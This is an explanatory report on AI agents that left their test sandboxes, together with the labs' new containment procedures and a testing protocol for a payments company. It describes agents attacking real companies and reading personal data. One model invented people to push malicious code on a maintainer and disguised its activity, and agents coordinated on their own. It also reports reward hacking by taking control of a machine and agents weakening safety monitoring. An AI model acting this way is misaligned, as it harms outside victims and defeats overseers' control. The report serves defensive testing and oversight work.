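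An unreleased research model went looking for a new target after the exercise shut down its original one at 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into a real company's application. It eventually recognised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped.

In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that only the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three cases. Anthropic later restarted that model from just before the decision to stop, and it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

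The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for abandoning the task didn't work. The model then moved on to a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test in the same environment. Again, the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access, and the fictional target shared a name with a real one. Neither lab names the victim, so it is unclear whether their models attacked the same one. Both labs had relied on a contractor's assurance that the environment was isolated, so a single mistake by that contractor could affect both.

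### Open internet access at AISI

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the cyber filters. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI acknowledges that it judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

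The agents had to break into a simulated network. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and one recipient, who was suspicious, opened the code only in an isolated environment.

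AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August account of incidents at outside testers covers the Irregular case and the same two GPT-5.6 Sol actions, so combining the two sources would count those two actions twice.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day, Out-Law reports, AISI disabled the models for all its users and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI stopped the test before investigating, whereas OpenAI had investigated first in June.

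The activity had still gone on for up to three days. The alert also depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous route, and general monitoring might have missed the same data on an ordinary connection. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says that no harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". AISI also says that in several cases success or failure depended on an attentive person, with no technical barrier as a backup.

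The case also shows how little a few incidents can reveal about a model. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, no Claude model tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. At AISI, however, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity and left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate. Anthropic's statement was accurate for the runs it covered, but a buyer would have been wrong to treat it as a description of Mythos 5.

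### How long each case took to notice

| Case | Assumption that failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The package server gave agents no way out | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days from the break-in; 69 from the first note between agents | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, and people whose exposed credentials the agents used |
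| Anthropic, three incidents reported in July | The exercises had no internet access | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Three organisations; the malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, January incident | No internet access, and a working way to abandon the task | Anthropic staff gathering records for METR | About seven months | The owner of the machine, and one person whose information the model read |
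| OpenAI model at Irregular | The exercise had no internet access | Irregular | No date given for the run | The owner of one website |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet only to fetch tools | AISI's security team | Up to three days | No known harm; the agent targeted a maintainer and others |

Detection times varied more than one would expect from the quality of the defences. Anthropic had complete transcripts and found three incidents within two days of deciding to look. AISI's monitoring raised an alert about odd traffic, and its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. A small company that records everything an agent does but reads the records only after a complaint would be in Anthropic's position, and two of Anthropic's victims never complained because they hadn't noticed.

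### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It pointed out that the models had false information about the internet, were doing the kind of task they had been given, and repeatedly described what they found as a simulation.

In its later assessment, Anthropic puts much more weight on the models' behaviour. It describes biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, where a model pursues a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

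An experiment with Mythos 5 did much to change the company's view. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but rarely did so once it had committed to its plan.

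Other results are weaker. When researchers paused the run and asked the model about its actions, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when they described the question as a private note. Tools that examine the model's internal state gave some hints that it doubted its own story. Anthropic considers those readings inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

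The researchers also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Some of these runs involved more than a day of work, so the payments company shouldn't expect a sentence at the top of the prompt to restrain an agent through an overnight run.

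OpenAI describes its incident as misaligned behaviour in an unusual situation and attributes it partly to training. In one training exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, and the biased reasoning it looked for did not increase as training went on. Both findings may be right, because the companies studied different models and different faults.

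The operational explanation still has considerable support. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI accepts that its own choices enabled its agents' actions. The January incident fits this explanation best, because the model tried repeatedly to give up and the harness prevented it.

OpenAI's incident fits this explanation worst. Nobody had left a connection open by mistake, the instructions were clear, and many agents acknowledged that they were breaking them. The May episodes also suggest that such behaviour isn't limited to hacking exercises, since those agents were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack something. That may be true of Claude, but the models OpenAI was training behaved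 this way without being told to attack anything.

Both explanations are needed, because the set-up determined whether an agent could reach a stranger's system and the model's behaviour determined what it did there. Calling an incident "operational" shouldn't reassure a customer, since a payments company with two security engineers is at least as likely to misconfigure a network as Anthropic or Irregular. Such a company can't retrain the model, but it can do its own network checks and plan for an agent to use any way out it finds.

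Outside reviewers may provide more helpful evidence. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to Anthropic employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. This access is considerably wider than what METR had at OpenAI. AISI also plans an independent review with METR.

### What the cases leave unknown

These reports can't be used to work out how often such incidents happen. They cover only incidents that somebody noticed or looked for, and most came to light within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure because other organisations then checked their records. Any incidents at companies that ran similar tests but never checked are missing from the count. The published cases also come from AI labs and their testers, so they are weak evidence of how often agents stray when used by an ordinary company's security team.

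They also don't show what would have happened under normal safeguards, because the testers had turned the cyber filters off. OpenAI says its standard filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and that a second model it uses to review risky actions would have caught most of the dangerous ones. The hundredfold drop it measured with its production harness is consistent with this. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

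The companies got most of these results by running safeguards on records of the agents' past actions. This shows that a filter detects the behaviour, but a persistent agent might have tried something else once blocked. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled it too.

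OpenAI reported in October that deployed agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, so problems of this kind also occur in deployment, not just in tests with the filters off.

The payments company would not have every normal safeguard in any case, because the access tier it needs for its copied network removes some filters, possibly including the ones that would have stopped these incidents. Its set-up would fall somewhere between an ordinary customer's and the ones that failed in July, and none of the published cases involved a set-up of that kind.

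## Testing procedures before internal deployment

The summer's incidents happened during tests, so a testing procedure has to cover the test environment as well as the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic published new procedures in August. Most of the changes are ordinary security measures, and a payments company can copy many of them on a smaller scale.

### OpenAI's plan of action

Before the incident, OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. The network rules varied by workload (a set of training or testing jobs). The shared package server let agents bypass those controls.

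OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which separate a program from the underlying computer more strictly than containers do. Two independent layers of network control surround each machine, so breaking one layer should not be enough for code to escape. High-risk workloads must have no route to the internet, directly or through another service. If a task needs web material, the workload can use only a restricted service that supplies cached pages. OpenAI also removed the package server from this environment and is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

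OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' recorded reasoning, but had not run them on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends this monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Fast detectors check each piece of text the model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The UK government's pilot spent about £1,400 per organisation on models in a month, so a 20% increase would add about £280.

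According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on an escape that looks different.

The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the June default, when on-call staff let a flagged run continue. But the June alert was accurate, and the responders knew that a test had caused it. The new rule would have helped only if they had not treated the alert as a false positive because it came from a test.

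OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses the work. The payments company can stop the work first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm would lose it only one night's search.

The new incident plan sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also specifies who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify others or approve a restart. In early July, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board, and the plan should make a repeat of this less likely.

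OpenAI now considers suspended workloads for restart individually rather than all together, based on each one's environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cyber tests. A significant number of workloads were still waiting to restart on 18 August, whereas in July OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests within two days.

OpenAI published the plan before it had finished building some parts, including a tool for halting tests across the company and automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert. The plan is good evidence of what OpenAI thinks went wrong, but not yet of how well the remedies work.

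### Anthropic's rules for itself and its contractors

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had already concluded in July that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs during them would have exposed the problem sooner.

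Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. By default, the sandbox's only outside connection may be to the model, and the tester keeps the access keys outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this before every evaluation.

The model then helps to test the sandbox by looking for weaknesses in the configuration and trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and Anthropic recommends running the test without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. The tester also has to confirm that each exercise has a solution.

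Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants these written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement such as "You have no internet access" would be false if someone had left a connection open.

During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic's monitor also blocks the out-of-scope action before it takes effect. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents.

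Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's sandbox software to reach something forbidden outside. Some models did use gaps left by wrong settings, but none compromised an outside system. A small company would probably make the same kind of mistake, so it should check its settings before it looks for unusual flaws in the sandbox.

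These practices don't apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5. In August, Anthropic was still preparing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without the cyber safeguards. With Red Team Access, the payments company would be in much the same position as those partners, so it should follow the stricter rules anyway. If it hires a testing firm instead, it should see the results of the isolation check or repeat the check itself, since a contractor's promise was not enough for Anthropic.

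| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI used a container for each run; Anthropic relied on the environment's configuration | OpenAI requires virtual machines for high-risk code; Anthropic has moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation |
| Internet paths | OpenAI's agents could reach a shared server with internet access; Anthropic's contractor had left a connection open | OpenAI bars direct and indirect routes for high-risk work; Anthropic requires a check before every evaluation |
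| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests involved; Anthropic mostly sampled transcripts afterwards | OpenAI monitors all tests in which its most capable models use tools; Anthropic requires live monitors that can end a run |
| Scope | Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet and set no limits on where to look | Anthropic requires targets, actions and boundaries, written as instructions |
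| Stopping | OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged run continue | OpenAI expects a pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Restarting | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding the compromise | OpenAI decides separately for each workload |

### Eight steps for a security organisation

Siddik draws a protocol from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Testers should state the objective and scope, list the tools, credentials and egress paths, and test those paths before the run. They should also keep network records and transcripts, and decide who will pause the work and notify others. The sequence below combines this protocol with the labs' new rules and adds the stages between a test and everyday use.

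The team should write down each pass condition before it sees the results, because people who have spent weeks preparing a tool will be tempted to excuse a narrow failure.

| Step | Pass condition | Who may stop it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the objective and scope | Two colleagues who didn't write it agree on which sample systems are allowed | Head of security | Siddik; Anthropic |
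| 2. List tools, credentials and egress | Every item has an owner and a reason, and the list covers what each reachable service can itself reach | Head of infrastructure | Siddik; OpenAI |
| 3. Check the isolation with no model present | Every forbidden connection fails, and the check detects one that staff open on purpose | Head of infrastructure | Anthropic |
| 4. Test on practice targets | The agent finds planted flaws, fails to escape under supervision, and stays in scope on tasks it can't finish | Any operator | Anthropic; Anthropic |
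| 5. Test with hostile input | The agent disobeys every planted instruction and still reports the planted flaws | Any operator | Siddik |
| 6. Run a supervised pilot | Staff keep up with the findings, and the network logs match the transcripts | Any operator | UK NCSC; UK government pilot |
| 7. Release to a few named staff | Three months without an unexplained connection or a failed stopping drill | Any operator; only the tool's owner may restart it | UK NCSC |
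| 8. Retest after each model or harness change | The new set-up passes steps 3 to 5 | Head of security | OpenAI |

The first three steps should come before anyone tries the tool, even informally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A customer can also test too late if an engineer first tries out an agent on an ordinary laptop to see whether it deserves a proper test.

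### The payments company tries the sequence

The security team starts with its riskier plan, the test on the copied network. The agent's objective is to find a route from a public web server to the payment database within eight hours. In the scope, the team allows only the copied network's addresses and instructs the agent to stop and report if a target is unavailable. Two colleagues use the scope to sort 20 sample addresses into allowed and forbidden. They disagree about a supplier's update server that appears in a configuration file, so the team adds a sentence forbidding suppliers' systems.

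The team spends two days taking inventory of the agent's tools and network connections. The agent will have a command line, a code search tool and a folder for notes. It needs one outside connection, to the model, and a relay outside the network will hold the key for that connection. The team finds no other route out of the network and proceeds to the next step.

In the third step, with no model running, a script on each of the network's 12 machines tries to connect to 200 addresses that should be out of reach. The step fails because one attempt succeeds. A program that monitors a server's health can still contact its maker's cloud service. The company had copied the live network's access rules to make the test realistic, and one of those rules permits this connection. The inventory was also wrong, because it didn't list the program's machine as having outside access.

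The head of infrastructure refuses to approve the test. The security team offers to block that one address, which would take five minutes. But OpenAI's narrow fix in July failed, so the head of infrastructure wants every inherited outbound rule removed. The team also adds a firewall outside the copied network that blocks all traffic except the connection to the model. A harmless substitute service receives the health reports, because a missing service could make some practice tasks impossible.

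The team then updates the inventory and repeats the whole check. To test the script, someone deliberately opens a forbidden connection, and the script detects it. After the team closes that connection, every connection attempt fails. The repair has taken three working days.

In the fourth step, the agent spends an afternoon under supervision trying to escape a smaller sandbox inside the network, and fails. It then attempts 20 practice tasks twice each. Ten contain planted flaws that staff have confirmed an agent can exploit, and ten have no solution within scope. The agent finds eight of the ten planted flaws and reports failure on the impossible tasks. By the rule of three, 40 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate as high as about 7%, so this result does not justify relaxing the isolation.

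For the hostile-input test, staff hide text in code comments, a log file and a web page. Some passages tell the agent to contact a listening machine that staff placed inside the test network. Others describe a planted flaw as a known false alarm. The agent makes no forbidden connection and reports all the flaws.

The pilot lasts four weeks, with two runs a week during office hours, few enough for the team to triage. A rule-based monitor ends a run if the agent tries to contact any address not on its permitted list. Anthropic allows monitors based on either rules or a second model, and rules are cheaper and easier to check. This monitor would miss harmful behaviour at permitted addresses, so an operator also watches each run. At the end of the pilot, the team compares every transcript with the network log before letting four named operators schedule runs at night.

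The steps before limited release take about seven weeks. Anthropic has updated the Mythos line about every ten weeks since April, so repeating the whole sequence for every model would leave little time to use the tool. For each new model, the company therefore repeats only steps 3 to 5 and supervises the first two runs. For a minor harness change, it repeats the isolation check and a few of the scope and hostile-input tests.

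### Evidence and judgement

Testing the connection with no model present is the best-supported step. All of Anthropic's incidents required an open connection, which this test would have found. It would probably have missed OpenAI's problem, because the agents used a server they had permission to reach. A careful inventory might have caught that problem by recording the server's own internet access, but it could not have revealed the unknown flaws in the server's software, which is why OpenAI now wants several independent barriers.

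Experimental evidence supports writing the scope as instructions. In Anthropic's reruns, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 from contacting a real company, but reminders lost their effect on Mythos 5 as it continued its work. OpenAI's agents also knowingly broke clear instructions. Written scope is worth having because it takes almost no effort, but it can't replace isolation.

The evidence for the tests on practice targets is weaker. Controlled tests reveal differences between models, but Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. It had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real and had no solution within scope. It has since added one, but another unusual situation could still produce behavior it doesn't expect. Studies have also established that planted text can mislead agents,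 but none shows that a small company's hostile-input test predicts how its agent will respond to a skilled attacker.

Supervised pilots have produced real findings for the UK government and others, but no published comparison shows that a pilot prevents accidents. The case for a limited release rests mostly on judgement, as do the numbers in the payments company's plan. The company has no data showing that three months is better than two, or that four operators are safer than eight.

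Retesting has more support. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error or from several small, seemingly unrelated changes, and recommends using AI agents to test important controls continuously. Its July restart shows the risk of changing a system without confirming that the new version is still secure. AISI's results also changed between versions of Mythos Preview. However, these cases don't show which tests to repeat or how often.

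### Realism against containment

Blocking internet access during a test can make the result less accurate, so AISI gave its agents access. Without it, an agent may score low because it lacks a tool rather than the skill. If a lab bases its safeguards on that score, the safeguards may be too weak for customers who can connect the same model to the internet.

Realism also matters in tests of whether an agent will stay in scope. Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulation results to real systems because the models that did harm had described their surroundings as simulated. A more lifelike target would give better evidence, but lifelike details can also mislead a model, as the shared company name did at Irregular.

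Testers learn more with an open internet connection, but their mistakes can then harm people outside the test, which is the basic argument for containment. In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to balance that benefit against the risk. Its August rules forbid internet access by default and allow exceptions for unreleased models only after Anthropic and the tester have considered whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI's test would have been hard to approve under those rules, because the agents' activity went on for up to three days before an alert.

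OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and what it expects for credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. Irregular is writing a white paper on containment. Outside testers have not yet agreed on a common standard.

Containment can also lead agents to look for a way out, as it did in May when it made some of OpenAI's routine training tasks impossible. Testers should therefore confirm that each capability task can be solved inside the sealed environment, and that the environment contains every tool and file the agent will need. Cached web pages and stand-ins for outside services can help, although they take time to prepare and testers will miss some of what is needed.

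The payments company should keep the agent contained during testing. It wants to know whether an intruder could move through its network, and it can copy that network without giving the agent internet access. A lab that wants to know what a criminal could do with a new model has a stronger reason to allow internet access, and it has the staff to monitor it. The lab should have to show that its monitoring works before the test starts.

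### Outside assessors and the White House deadlines

A company that checks its own tests may overlook the same things twice, so both labs have started to bring in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

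Those removals limit what everyone else can check. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about redactions in a METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not supply the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone.

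OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

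OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy OpenAI's separate commitment to the White House. This gap in access matters because the signs of trouble before the Hugging Face incident were spread across training, testing and security teams, so an assessor with a narrow assignment could easily have seen only one of them.

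The White House commitment comes from a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates they agreed with the administration's AI task force in December:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
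| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review its compliance | End of January 2027 |

The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording describes the summer's incidents well. But the standards are internal, so a company could meet the deadline with a weak one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary.

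The payments company still needs its own checks. The assessors' reports on how providers train, test and monitor models may help it choose a provider, but the assessors will not find the forgotten rule in its copied network. The company already pays outside penetration testers every year, and it could ask them to spend a day inside that network looking for a way out.
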